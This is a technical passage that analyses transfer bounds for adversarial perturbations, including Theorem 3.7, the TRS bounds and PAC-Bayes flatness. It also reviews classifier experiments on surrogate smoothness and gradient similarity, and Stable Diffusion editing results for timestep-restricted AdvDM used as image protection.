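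The proof then compares the reach on the surrogate with the reach on the target. If u_F and u_G are the two gradients scaled to length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2s(x)), by the law of cosines, and this is at most √(2 − 2S). Since δ is shorter than ε, its two reaches can differ by at most ε√(2 − 2S). A perturbation that breaks the surrogate therefore has a reach on the target greater than

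r = c_F − ε√(2 − 2S)

On the target, the proof assumes that curvature works against the protector:

L_G(x + δ) ≥ L_G(x) + δ · ∇L_G(x) − βε²/2

The target's loss therefore exceeds L₂ whenever the reach on the target is greater than c_G, whichever image the protector has perturbed.

The last step turns these distances into a probability. The reach on the target exceeds r with probability at least 1 − α, and it can never fall below −ε. Its average is therefore at least (1 − α)r − αε. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average, applies to ε minus the reach and gives

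P(reach on target ≤ c_G) ≤ [ε(1 + α) − r(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G)

Subtracting this and the other three failure probabilities from 1 gives Theorem 3.7.

The proof shows why a smoother surrogate can help a perturbation transfer. On a sharp surrogate, a perturbation can cross the threshold through curvature, with little movement along the gradient. That success may depend on fine detail in the surrogate's loss, and the proof does not show that any of it transfers to the target. On a smooth surrogate, curvature can add very little, so the perturbation must move further along the gradient. If the target's gradient points in a similar direction, most of this movement also raises the target's loss.

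The theorem applies to any perturbation δ that breaks the surrogate often enough, regardless of how the protector found it. It is therefore separate from the idea that PGD follows gradients more reliably on a smooth loss, and both effects could be present at once.

### A worked example

Suppose that ε = 1, α = 0.05, both risks are zero and c_G = 0.2. The surrogate's loss has to rise by 1 to reach L₁, and its gradient has length 1.25 at every image. If the surrogate has β = 0.5, then c_F = (1 − 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6. If it has β = 0, c_F rises to 0.8. c_G stays at 0.2 because the target is the same.

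| Worst-case similarity S | Possible loss of reach, ε√(2 − 2S) | Bound at c_F = 0.6 | Bound at c_F = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.84 | −0.60 |

At S = 0.98, removing the surrogate's curvature raises the guaranteed transfer probability from about 0.11 to 0.35. But a similarity of 0.98 is an angle of only about 11 degrees, and the bound falls quickly as the angle grows. At 0.90, or about 26 degrees, only the smoother surrogate has a positive bound, and at 0.50 neither does. When the bound is negative, the theorem gives no information about whether the perturbation transfers.

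### When the bound guarantees anything

The formula is easier to interpret after some algebra, which Chen and colleagues do not carry out. It is equal to

[(1 − α)(c_F − ε√(2 − 2S) − c_G) − 2αε] / (ε − c_G) − (γ_F + γ_G)

The limits below also follow from the theorem and are not part of its published statement.

First, the formula is valid only if c_G < ε, because Markov's inequality needs a positive denominator. The theorem as stated omits this condition, and without it the formula can give impossible values. With c_G = 1.2, c_F = 0.6, S = 0.98 and the example's other values unchanged, the formula gives a lower bound of 4.3 on the transfer probability. The condition requires the slope of the target's loss to outweigh its curvature at every image, and it isn't obvious that a pipeline with 100 denoising steps meets this requirement.

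Given that condition, the bound can be positive only if

c_F − ε√(2 − 2S) > c_G

This requirement is demanding because c_F is a minimum over images and c_G is a maximum. The smallest reach any image needs on the surrogate, minus the possible loss of reach between the models, must still exceed the largest reach any image needs on the target. In practice, the protector must set L₁ high, so that the attack overshoots on the surrogate, and L₂ low, accepting only modest damage on the target.

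The same inequality sets a minimum for S. If at least one clean image is at or below the target's threshold, c_G cannot be negative. c_F must also be less than ε, because otherwise no perturbation within the budget could break the surrogate. The loss of reach, ε√(2 − 2S), must therefore be less than ε, so S must be greater than 1/2, which corresponds to a worst-case angle of less than 60 degrees.

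The minimum for S is probably higher for the attacks that protectors use, because a perturbation with a limit on each colour value cannot line up perfectly with a typical gradient. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, the greatest possible reach is about 80% of the converted Euclidean budget, and the minimum for S rises to about 0.68. By comparison, two random directions in a space with 786,432 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.001. The gradients of two related models are not random, but S is the worst case over all images and noise samples, so exceeding 0.68 is a demanding requirement.

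Chen and colleagues do not measure this worst case or estimate c_F or c_G. They report the average similarity between gradients at different timesteps of the denoising network, not the similarity between the denoising network and the editing pipeline.

Part of the minimum similarity comes from a loose step in the proof. If δ has length ε and points along the surrogate's gradient, its reach on the target is ε·s(x), which is positive for any positive similarity. The proof only gives ε(1 − √(2 − 2S)), which falls to zero at S = 1/2, so the 1/2 threshold is a limit of this theorem rather than of transfer itself.

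The theorem's lower bound is also uninformative when the surrogate and target are the same model, with the same labels and equal thresholds, so that S = 1. Every perturbation that breaks one then breaks the other, and the true transfer probability is at least 1 − α − γ_F. But at every image, the expression inside c_F is smaller than the one inside c_G, because the curvature term is subtracted in one and added in the other. Hence c_F ≤ c_G, and the bound is never positive, even though perturbations transfer at least 95% of the time with α = 0.05 and no risk.

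This affects the classifier versions too. *TRS* and Zhang and colleagues summarise the bound as C − k√(1 − S) and take both C and k to be positive. They reason that c_G is small, because curvature is low compared with the budget and the target's gradient is fairly large. But C is the value of the bound at S = 1, so C cannot be positive for two identical classifiers. A small c_G isn't enough to make C positive, because c_F must also exceed c_G by a clear margin.

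### What the last step of the proof costs

Much of the weakness comes from Markov's inequality, and whenever the bound is positive the proof can do without it. Before that step, the proof has already shown that the reach on the target is r or less with probability at most α. If r ≥ c_G, the reach is also c_G or less with probability at most α. The target then survives at most that often, and

P(transfer) ≥ 1 − 2α − γ_F − γ_G

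This direct bound is at least as strong as Theorem 3.7 wherever the theorem gives a positive value. In the worked example at S = 0.98, the direct bound is 0.90 for both surrogates, while the theorem's bounds are 0.11 and 0.35.

In the direct version, smoothness only helps to satisfy the condition r ≥ c_G. Once a surrogate meets that condition, making it smoother adds nothing to the guarantee. The guarantee in Theorem 3.7 does grow steadily with c_F, and so with smoothness, but this growth comes from Markov's inequality. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect disruption to rise gradually with t.

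The direct version still fails for identical models because c_F is at most c_G. The failure comes from the proof's worst-case treatment of curvature, which lets curvature help the protector on the surrogate and hurt the protector on the target, even when the two models are the same function.

*TRS* contains another lower bound that does not depend on gradients or smoothness. Suppose two binary classifiers each mislabel at most a fraction q of clean images. Suppose also that the attack shifts the distribution of images by at most ρ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. If the attack fools one classifier with probability at least 1 − α, it fools the other with probability at least 1 − α − 2q − ρ.

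This fits the intuition that accurate classifiers have similar decision boundaries, but it gives no information about ordinary adversarial examples. If each image has one true label and the perturbation does not change that label, the images that the first classifier mislabels have probability at most q before the attack and at least 1 − α after it. So ρ is at least 1 − α − q, and the guarantee for the second classifier is at most −q.

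### Curvature relative to the gradient

After stating the theorem, Chen and colleagues remark that a protector can raise the bound by choosing a surrogate with a smaller β. This holds if everything else stays the same. For a single image, the expression inside c_F splits into two parts:

(L₁ − L_F(x)) / ‖∇L_F(x)‖ − (β / ‖∇L_F(x)‖) · ε²/2

The first part is the perturbation size the surrogate would require if its loss were linear. The second is the most that curvature could reduce that size.

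Rescaling the loss and its threshold together leaves both parts of the bound unchanged. Like PGD, the bound therefore depends on curvature relative to the gradient norm, not on β alone.

If nothing else changed with t, the shrinking image factor √ᾱ_t would lower the denoising network's share of this ratio about eightfold between t = 100 and t = 900 and leave the encoder's share unchanged.

The first part of c_F makes timesteps harder to compare. If the gap between the clean loss and L₁ is fixed, an eightfold smaller gradient requires eight times the reach. If t = 100 required a reach of 0.2ε, t = 900 would require 1.6ε, which exceeds the perturbation budget. The protector therefore has to lower the gap in proportion to the gradient. This keeps the first part constant, so only the second part shrinks.

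In the worked example, the first part is 0.8 and the second is 0.2 for the sharper surrogate. Reducing relative curvature eightfold would lower the second part to 0.025 and raise c_F from 0.6 to 0.775. At S = 0.98, the bound of Theorem 3.7 would then rise from about 0.11 to 0.32.

The measured gradient norms cannot show whether this happens, or whether S stays the same as t changes. A timestep with lower relative curvature could have a gradient at a larger angle to the target's, and the bound is very sensitive to that angle.

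### The upper bound, and smoothness as a defence

*TRS* uses smoothness for the opposite purpose, to prevent transfer between classifiers, and this calls for an upper bound. For untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success, the bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²]

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the average losses of the two classifiers on clean images, B is an upper limit on their gradient norms, and S_max is the highest gradient similarity over all images and labels. The term ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either classifier assigns to any wrong label on a clean image. The result holds only if the budget is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

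The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two models' gradients. Every perturbation is at least half that angle away from one of the gradients. When the gradients are far apart, the perturbation therefore raises one model's loss less for its size, and it can fool that model only on images where the clean loss was already high. Markov's inequality limits how common such images are.

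When ξ_F = ξ_G = 0.05, ℓ_min = 3, εB = 1.4 and the gradients are perpendicular (S_max = 0), the upper bound on transfer is 0.91 for βε² = 0.5, which rules out very little. If the models are smoother, with βε² = 0.2, the bound falls to 0.24. So for models with dissimilar gradients, greater smoothness lowers the upper bound on transfer.

Perpendicular gradients alone have little effect in this formula, reducing the factor on εB from 2, its value for parallel gradients, to about 1.71. Without smoothness, the curvature term can easily outweigh this reduction. *TRS* illustrates the problem with two decision boundaries that wind around each other. The boundaries can be arbitrarily close, so a perturbation that crosses one will usually cross the other, even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. In the paper's MNIST test with a perturbation budget of 0.1, an ensemble trained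 only for dissimilar gradients classified none of the attacked digits correctly.

This is why the training method penalises large gradients as well as similar ones. It measures similarity by the absolute value of the cosine, because minimising the cosine itself would push the gradients towards opposite directions and make the classifiers contradictory rather than just different.

The lower and upper bounds are consistent because smoothness makes the gradients at the clean image a better guide to what happens after the perturbation, but does not by itself make transfer more or less likely. When β = 0, both losses are linear, and the gradient at x fully determines how much the loss changes between x and x + δ. A step along the surrogate's gradient then raises the target's loss if the two gradients are similar and leaves it unchanged if they are perpendicular. When β is large, the gradients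 at x are a less reliable guide, since two models may react quite differently to a perturbation even if their gradients agree at x, or both be fooled by it even if their gradients disagree.

As β falls, the lower bound rises and the upper bound falls, so *TRS* concludes that gradient similarity and transferability are more strongly linked in smooth models. Smooth models can therefore suit both a protector, who needs a surrogate whose gradients agree with the target's, and a defender, who wants classifiers whose gradients don't agree.

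Chen and colleagues adapt only the lower bound to diffusion models. The argument for the upper bound would also work with loss thresholds, since it needs only Taylor's theorem and the half-angle. It would give researchers choosing a timestep a reason to avoid surrogates that are smooth but have gradients nearly perpendicular to the pipeline's.

### A smoother surrogate may be harder to fool

The comparison of c_F = 0.6 with c_F = 0.8 kept α at 0.05, but α may be higher for a smoother surrogate. If curvature contributes less, the perturbation has to raise the loss almost entirely through its reach, which the budget limits. On some images the loss will no longer exceed L₁, and this raises α.

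The bound is sensitive to α. At S = 0.98, the smoother surrogate in the example loses its advantage if α rises from 0.05 to about 0.13, and its bound reaches zero at about 0.17. The direct bound is less sensitive, falling by only 0.02 for each increase of 0.01 in α, but it becomes useless once the attack fails on half the images.

Zhang and colleagues treat the fooling probability, 1 − α, as a separate requirement for a good surrogate. They use PGD as a strong default attack to keep it high, then study smoothness and gradient similarity among surrogates that the attack can still fool. A protector can also lower the threshold L₁, which makes the attack succeed on the surrogate more often but reduces c_F. The theorem holds for every L₁, so its best guarantee comes from the value that balances success rate and c_F, which can differ between timesteps.

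## What experiments on image classifiers show about smoothness and gradient similarity

In the lower bound, smoothness and gradient similarity can vary independently, but training methods that make a classifier smoother usually also change the direction of its gradients. Experiments on classifiers show the combined effect of the two properties on transferability. They also measure curvature directly, which Chen and colleagues found too computationally demanding for Stable Diffusion.

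### Simpler surrogates

Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data, for example by penalising large weights. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained strongly and weakly regularised versions of several kinds of classifier. They then attacked one classifier at a time and tested the perturbed images on the others.

The main test used handwritten eights and nines. The researchers trained the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 digits each, and repeated the test on ten random splits of the data. Attacks crafted on strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, most clearly at medium perturbation sizes. This held even when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of their digits. A test on Android malware supported this conclusion.

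Demontis and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of the loss. A complex model's loss has many local peaks, so a gradient-based attack tends to stop at one close to the original image. These peaks depend on the training data, so a target trained on different data may not share them. Consistent with this, attacks transferred less well from surrogates whose loss varied more between training sets. A drawback of simple surrogates was that attacks needed larger perturbations to fool them.

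Gradient similarity enters through a short calculation. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, the best perturbation of Euclidean length ε points along the surrogate's gradient, and it raises the target's loss by

ε · s(x) · ‖∇L_G(x)‖

A white-box attack, which uses the target's own gradient, would raise the loss by ε · ‖∇L_G(x)‖. The similarity s(x) is therefore the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves. When the attack limits the change to each colour value, as in PGD, the fraction depends on how often the surrogate's and target's gradients agree in sign, with more weight on entries where the target's gradient is large.

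Neither the surrogate's gradient norm nor its smoothness appears in this formula. As long as the loss is nearly linear, a smoother surrogate helps only if its gradient is also closer to the target's. Once the perturbation is large enough for the gradient to change along its path, smoothness has an effect separate from gradient similarity.

The advice to choose a simple surrogate applies to targets with fixed weights. Demontis and colleagues also tested poisoning attacks, which insert perturbed examples into the target's training data. For these attacks, the best surrogates were generally about as complex as the target, although simple logistic and ridge classifiers transferred better to linear targets. For most classifiers, the poisoning objective varied little between training sets, so reducing that variation mattered less than matching the target's gradients. In a face-recognition test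 with 300 training images, simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly.

Poisoning is more like attacking a fine-tuning target than attacking an editing target. The comparison is loose because poisoned examples made up at most 20% of the training data, whereas an imitator may train only on perturbed images.

### Why a little robustness helps

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by perturbing its training images to raise the loss, then updating the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The "little robustness" effect is that training with small perturbations makes the classifier a better surrogate, but with large ones the advantage shrinks and can disappear.

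Zhang and colleagues studied how the training budget affects transfer success, using ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images, and ResNet50 classifiers on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. They trained three classifiers for each budget. As the budget increased, transfer success rose and then fell on both datasets, but the best budget depended on the dataset and the size of the attack.

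The effect also appeared on Alibaba Cloud's commercial image-recognition service. With an attack budget of 8/255, perturbations from an ordinary ImageNette surrogate succeeded 18.6% of the time. Training the surrogate with a Euclidean budget of 1 raised this to 35.0%, while a budget of 5 lowered it to 15.6%. With an attack budget of 16/255, the three rates were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%, so the surrogate trained with a budget of 5 also beat the ordinary one.

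To explain the effect, Zhang and colleagues measured two quantities at each training budget:

- They computed the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the image and averaged it over a sample of images.
- They computed the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the gradient of each of several targets, again averaged over images.

As the training budget grew, curvature dropped steeply and then levelled off, while gradient similarity declined gradually. A small budget therefore increases smoothness substantially and reduces similarity only slightly. Raising the budget further continues to reduce similarity but adds little smoothness.

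Training against worst-case perturbations reduces curvature because it penalises σ, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. If a training image is at a local minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about σε²/2. The penalty on σ therefore grows with the square of the perturbation budget ε.

Zhang and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that similarity falls because some perturbed training images lie outside the distribution of natural images, so the surrogate learns from different data than the target. They tested the broader idea with four common data augmentations. Mixup and CutMix combine pairs of images and their labels, Cutout masks part of an image, and label smoothing shifts some of a label's probability from the correct class to the others.

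Similarity fell in almost every case, although Cutout made little difference on ImageNette. The three methods that change labels reduced it the most. On CIFAR-10, the strongest version of CutMix lowered the success rate against a ResNet50 target from 54.3% to 13.5% at a budget of 4/255. These results support a link between altered training data and lower similarity, but they don't show that unnatural images cause the decline under adversarial training.

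Label smoothing made the classifiers smoother on both datasets but also made them worse surrogates. The average cosine similarity between their gradients and those of a VGG16 target was 0.047, compared with 0.141 for standard training. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack success rate against VGG16 fell from 42.3% to about 28% for both the weakest and the strongest label smoothing.

### Training a surrogate to be smooth

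A researcher can also regularise gradients without changing the training data. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. Input-gradient regularisation adds the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image to the training loss. Jacobian regularisation instead penalises the gradients of all the class scores. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) works on the weights θ, and looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low training loss:

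minimise over θ: max L(θ′) subject to ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ

All these methods lowered the measured curvature, and the two input penalties lowered it most. Penalising the gradient norm therefore tends to reduce curvature in trained classifiers. This supports using the norm as a proxy for curvature when comparing training methods, but not when comparing timesteps of one network.

The CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation budget of 4/255 show why smoothness alone is a poor predictor of transferability. The last three columns give the share of perturbed images that fooled each target.

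| Surrogate training | Average cosine with VGG16 | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 42.3% | 54.3% | 70.7% |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 0.139 | 55.6% | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.185 | 65.8% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 76.1% | 88.5% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 0.219 | 70.1% | 83.1% | 91.5% |

The first two rows nearly isolate the effect of surrogate smoothness on attacks against VGG16. Input-gradient regularisation made the surrogate much smoother but barely changed the cosine similarity, and the attack success rate rose by 13 percentage points. However, the smoother surrogate did worse than the standard one against DenseNet121.

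That shortfall is specific to the small budget. At 8/255, input-gradient regularisation reached 96.9% against DenseNet121, compared with 93.0% for standard training. This would be expected if smoothness matters more for larger perturbations, because the gradient can change direction more over a longer distance.

The ranking also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat input-gradient regularisation in 11 of 12 comparisons across four targets and three attack budgets, but on ImageNette it lost 11 of 12. For example, with an attack budget of 8/255 against DenseNet121 on ImageNette, the success rate was 42.7% for a surrogate with standard training, 72.8% with SAM, 85.6% with input-gradient regularisation, and 93.6% with SAM and Jacobian regularisation combined.

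Zhang and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the earlier claim that simpler models make better surrogates. The results don't refute it, because Demontis and colleagues made the claim about averages and compared complexity only between models of the same kind. But a protector can't rank surrogates from different training methods by smoothness alone.

The lower bound needs a worst-case cosine similarity above 1/2, but even the average in the table is only 0.141, an angle of about 82 degrees. Perturbations from the standard surrogate still fooled VGG16 71.4% of the time at 8/255. The bound therefore does not explain the success rates, though the experiments can support its prediction that smoothness and similarity help.

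### How much each property explains

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how strongly each property of the surrogate correlates with transfer success. Against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for gradient similarity fell from 0.91 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.54 to 0.75. Against DenseNet121, the correlation for similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.59 and the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.42 to 0.70, so smoothness had the stronger correlation at the larger budget.

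Across CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, similarity had the higher correlation in 22 of the 24 combinations of target and budget. Both exceptions were on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255.

A linear regression on smoothness and similarity explained between 77% and 92% of the variance in success rates on CIFAR-10, and between 69% and 85% on ImageNette. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate raised these shares by at most five percentage points. The two added factors could still matter in general, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately used accurate surrogates and a strong attack, which left little room for either factor to make a difference.

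The regression is also limited because many of the surrogates come from the same few training methods at different strengths, so they are not independent observations. At 16/255, many success rates on CIFAR-10 are close to 100%, which compresses the differences between good surrogates and may explain some of the change in the correlations.

For a protector choosing a timestep, the most useful result is that similarity usually predicts success better than smoothness does.

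### Smooth inputs, flat weights and flat maxima

The literature uses "smooth" and "flat" for three easily confused properties. One is smoothness in the input, which concerns changes to the image while the weights stay fixed. Both the lower bound and Chen and colleagues' argument for large timesteps involve this property.

A model is flat in its weights if small changes to them raise the training loss only slightly while the training images stay fixed. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to find such weights. Early stopping keeps the weights from an earlier point in training, but an undertrained model isn't necessarily flat in its weights or smooth in its input.

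Smoothness and gradient similarity are related, but one does not reliably produce the other. On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) made surrogates much less smooth in input space than the input penalties did, yet attacks made on SAM surrogates usually transferred better. This advantage probably comes from gradient similarity. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tried, only SAM consistently brought a surrogate's gradients closer to those of classifiers trained in every other way. They suggest that attacking a SAM model resembles attacking an average of many models, but call this speculative.

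SAM also coincided with better transfer from vision transformers, which are usually weak surrogates. With a budget of 16/255, perturbations from a SAM-trained transformer fooled each of the six target classifiers more often than those from the standard version, even though the SAM version was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%). SAM may explain only part of the improvement in transfer, because the standard version was also trained with large-scale pretraining and strong data augmentation, while the SAM version was not.

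Moving a surrogate away from a good set of weights can make attacks transfer less well. One way to build an ensemble is to continue training a finished model at a high learning rate and save copies along the way. Zhang and colleagues did this with a model trained by sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). When they continued with ordinary training, the success rate against ResNet50 at a perturbation budget of 4/255 fell from 76.8% with the original model alone to 70.8% with the ensemble. Continuing with SAM instead raised the rate from 76.8% to 81.5%.

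The third property, a flat maximum, belongs to the perturbed image. The surrogate stays the same, and the attack looks for an image whose loss is high and remains high nearby. Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) does this by maximising the lowest loss in a neighbourhood of the perturbed image. With x′ for the perturbed image and B(x′) for its neighbourhood, RAP solves

maximise over x′: min L(u) subject to u in B(x′)

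with x′ still inside the usual perturbation budget. Suppose one candidate has a loss of 10 that drops to 2 a short distance away, while another has a loss of 7 that never drops below 6 nearby. PGD prefers the first candidate and RAP prefers the second. The idea is that the target's loss surface differs somewhat from the surrogate's, so a narrow peak on one may not be a peak on the other.

Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN) subtracts a multiple of the gradient's length, measured at random points near the perturbed image, from the loss that the attack maximizes. It resembles input-gradient regularisation, but it changes the image rather than the model's weights.

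Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, relate the two methods through a more general objective:

maximise mean(L) − λ · spread(L)

The mean and standard deviation come from points sampled around the perturbed image. The NCS method also moves each sampled point slightly in a direction that should make the objective worse, so that the attack is optimised for unfavourable neighbours. NCS becomes RAP with a single sample and a suitable neighbourhood, and it approximates PGN when the neighbourhood is small and the extra move is removed.

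The mean is essential because flatness alone does not make an attack succeed. An unperturbed image may lie in a wide region where the loss is low everywhere and so has almost no spread. The default settings in Qiu and colleagues make λ, the weight on the spread penalty, only about 0.0006. Unless the spread is far larger than the mean, the penalty hardly affects the objective, so averaging over neighbours and preparing for bad ones probably account for most of the method's effect.

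Qiu and colleagues report that their attack transfers better than the best earlier method with half the computation. By default, it still samples 20 neighbours in each of 10 iterations. Sampling 20 neighbours in each of AdvDM's 40 iterations would require 800 gradient computations instead of 40.

AdvDM already does something similar to neighbourhood sampling, because it adds fresh noise to the latent at every iteration. The noising formula can be rewritten as

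x_t = √ᾱ_t · (E(x) + r_t · n), with r_t = √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t)

In Stable Diffusion, r_t is about 0.34 at t = 100 and about 8 at t = 900. An attack at large t therefore averages its gradients over a much wider neighbourhood of the latent, which could make the perturbation less dependent on fine details of the surrogate. The comparison with image classifiers is imperfect because the noise n is also the target of the noise-prediction loss, so each sample of n changes the loss as well as the input.

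### Why flatness is not enough

A more recent bound separates what an attack can control on its surrogates from how different the targets are. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treat the surrogates and the possible targets as two probability distributions over models. They define the attack's risk so that a lower value means a more successful attack, which is why they call "flat minima" what Qiu and colleagues call "flat maxima". In words, their bound is

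risk on targets ≤ average risk on surrogates + sharpness penalty + discrepancy penalty

The sharpness penalty depends on the loss around the perturbed image. The discrepancy penalty measures how much the two distributions of models differ in ways that matter to the attack.

The analysis starts from the PAC-Bayes theorem, a standard result in learning theory that bounds the gap between a model's error on training data and its error on new data. Here, the attacked surrogates replace the training data and the unseen targets replace the new data. The standard theorem requires both to come from the same distribution. An attack from a ResNet-50 to a vision transformer violates this, and the discrepancy penalty accounts for the difference between the two distributions.

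Under this bound, an attack could therefore find a perfectly flat optimum on its surrogates and still have no useful guarantee, because the discrepancy penalty would remain. An attack on more surrogates would have the same problem if they all resembled one another and none resembled the target.

Zheng and colleagues use the bound to derive DRAP, an attack designed to reduce both penalties. It selects surrogates that are vulnerable in different ways, then applies a RAP-style worst-case step to each. In tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of ImageNet-style images, DRAP achieved higher success rates than 23 other attacks, and both diversity and flatness contributed. These results support combining the two, although an upper bound doesn't show that either is necessary for transfer.

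These studies of SAM, NCS and DRAP all use classifiers, so they provide no direct evidence that the methods improve perturbations made on diffusion models. RAP, PGN and NCS would be the easiest to try, because they change only the attack and could run on existing Stable Diffusion weights. SAM would require retraining or fine-tuning the diffusion model.

The bound behind DRAP does not carry over directly either, because it assumes that surrogates and targets perform the same task under the same loss. Here the surrogate makes a single noise prediction, while the target produces a finished edit. Separating the bound's two penalties still helps in thinking about timesteps. Drawing t only from 801 to 900 may give the protector smoother surrogates, but it also makes them less varied, and they could be further from the pipeline that the protector wants to disrupt.

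## Restricting the timesteps when the target is image editing

On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, sampling the timestep t only from 801 to 900 turned AdvDM from an almost ineffective attack on image variation into one of the strongest that Chen and colleagues tested. Their ablations rule out some simple explanations for this, but they do not show that smoothness is the cause.

### The editing experiments

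Chen and colleagues tested image variation and inpainting on 100 images each, with five prompts per image. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks used the usual budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. The editing pipelines used an edit strength of 0.7 and a guidance scale of 7.5. One target, InstructPix2Pix, is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to follow editing instructions and has no edit-strength setting.

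The table gives the FID between the edits and the original images, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the surrogate. The encoder attack is Mist with w = 0. A higher FID means more disruption.

| Target | No attack | AdvDM | Encoder attack | AdvDM 800–900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 164.3 | 166.9 | 181.7 | 202.6 |
| Variation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 166.5 | 173.8 | 181.7 | 200.7 |
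| Variation, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 195.8 | 213.7 | 233.4 | 251.6 |
| Variation, InstructPix2Pix | 130.4 | 180.0 | 156.4 | 188.6 |
| Inpainting, SD-Inpainting | 108.0 | 145.8 | 156.3 | 161.8 |
| Inpainting, SD-2-Inpainting | 105.8 | 143.2 | 163.7 | 168.9 |

When version 1.4 was both surrogate and target, ordinary AdvDM raised the FID by 2.6 points, while AdvDM 800–900 raised it by 38.3. With version 1.5 in both roles, ordinary AdvDM left the FID at 166.5, while AdvDM 800–900 raised it to 200.6.

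Ordinary AdvDM is a weak baseline here. The encoder attack and a chain attack each raised the FID on version 1.4 by about 18 points, so the restricted attack beats the best unrestricted ones by about 20 points, compared with 36 for ordinary AdvDM. In inpainting, the restricted attack leads the encoder attack by only about 5 points after 40 steps. After 500 steps, the lead grows to 16 points on SD-Inpainting and 38 on SD-2-Inpainting.

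The same restriction helps Mist only if the Monte Carlo loss has enough weight. With w = 5, restricting the timesteps raised Mist's FID on version 1.4 from 166.9 to 204.5. With w = 1, the FID rose only from 181.4 to 184.2, presumably because the encoder loss dominates at that weight.

Other measures support the result on version 1.4. The CLIP-IQA score for how natural an image looks was 0.45 for edits of clean images, 0.45 with AdvDM and 0.30 with AdvDM 800–900. The Inception Scores, in the same order, were 16.6, 15.3 and 11.4. The similarity between edit and prompt fell much less, from 34.5 without an attack to 33.5 with AdvDM 800–900. The restricted perturbation therefore seems to spoil the look of the edit more than its content. The example images are consistent with this, as a lattice-like texture covers the whole picture.

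With InstructPix2Pix, by contrast, ordinary AdvDM already raised FID by 49.6 points, and restricting the timesteps added only 8.6. The quality scores hardly changed. In one example, the restricted attack changed the subject of the picture from a man blowing out candles on a cake to a head with candles burning above it.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the results for all ten ranges of 100 timesteps. Perturbations made on version 1.4 had little effect against that version at small t and the most effect above t = 800. Against version 2.1, their effect grew with each higher range. This ranking holds for editing but reverses for textual inversion.

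### How much of the difference could be noise

The results have no error bars, and the samples are small for FID. Five prompts for each of 100 images give 500 edits if the pipeline generates one edit per prompt. FID needs the covariance matrix of 2,048 features, and 100 original images are too few to determine it. Small samples also tend to inflate FID, but every attack in a comparison uses the same number of images, so much of this inflation should cancel in the difference between two attacks' FIDs.

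Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the same encoder, so running the encoder attack on each amounts to running one attack twice. The two sets of FID values differ by 0.1 to 2.4 points across the six targets, which gives a rough measure of random variation.

By this standard, the 36-point gap between AdvDM and AdvDM 800–900 on version 1.4 is far too large to be noise. The 8.6-point gap on InstructPix2Pix is probably also real, but ordinary AdvDM's 2.6-point effect on version 1.4 might not be. Both runs used the same images, so the check covers only randomness in the attack and the editing. A different set of 100 photographs could change the values by more.

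JPEG compression also shrinks the restricted attack's advantage. At quality 85, AdvDM 800–900 scored 177.5 on version 1.4 and the encoder attack scored 174.8. At quality 65, AdvDM 800–900 scored 168.0 and the encoder attack 170.6. Many websites recompress uploaded photographs, so these figures may be the more relevant ones for someone protecting their images.

### More iterations do not close the gap

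AdvDM 800–900 does not seem to outperform ordinary AdvDM only because it reaches a good perturbation faster. Chen and colleagues ran both attacks for more iterations on image variation, with version 1.4 as surrogate and target. Ordinary AdvDM reached an FID of 173.8 after 1,000 iterations, still far below the 202.6 that the restricted attack reached after 40. After 500 iterations, the restricted attack reached 243.9.

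The appendix gives the same figures for ordinary AdvDM at 500 iterations as at 1,000, which looks like a copying error. The main text gives 170.7 for 500 iterations, and the gap remains with either value.

Faster convergence therefore can't explain the improvement. In 1,000 iterations, ordinary AdvDM takes about 100 steps at timesteps between 801 and 900, more than twice as many as the restricted attack takes in total. Those steps evidently help little when mixed with some 900 steps at other timesteps. PGD's steps are all the same size, so steps at less useful timesteps can undo the progress made at useful ones.

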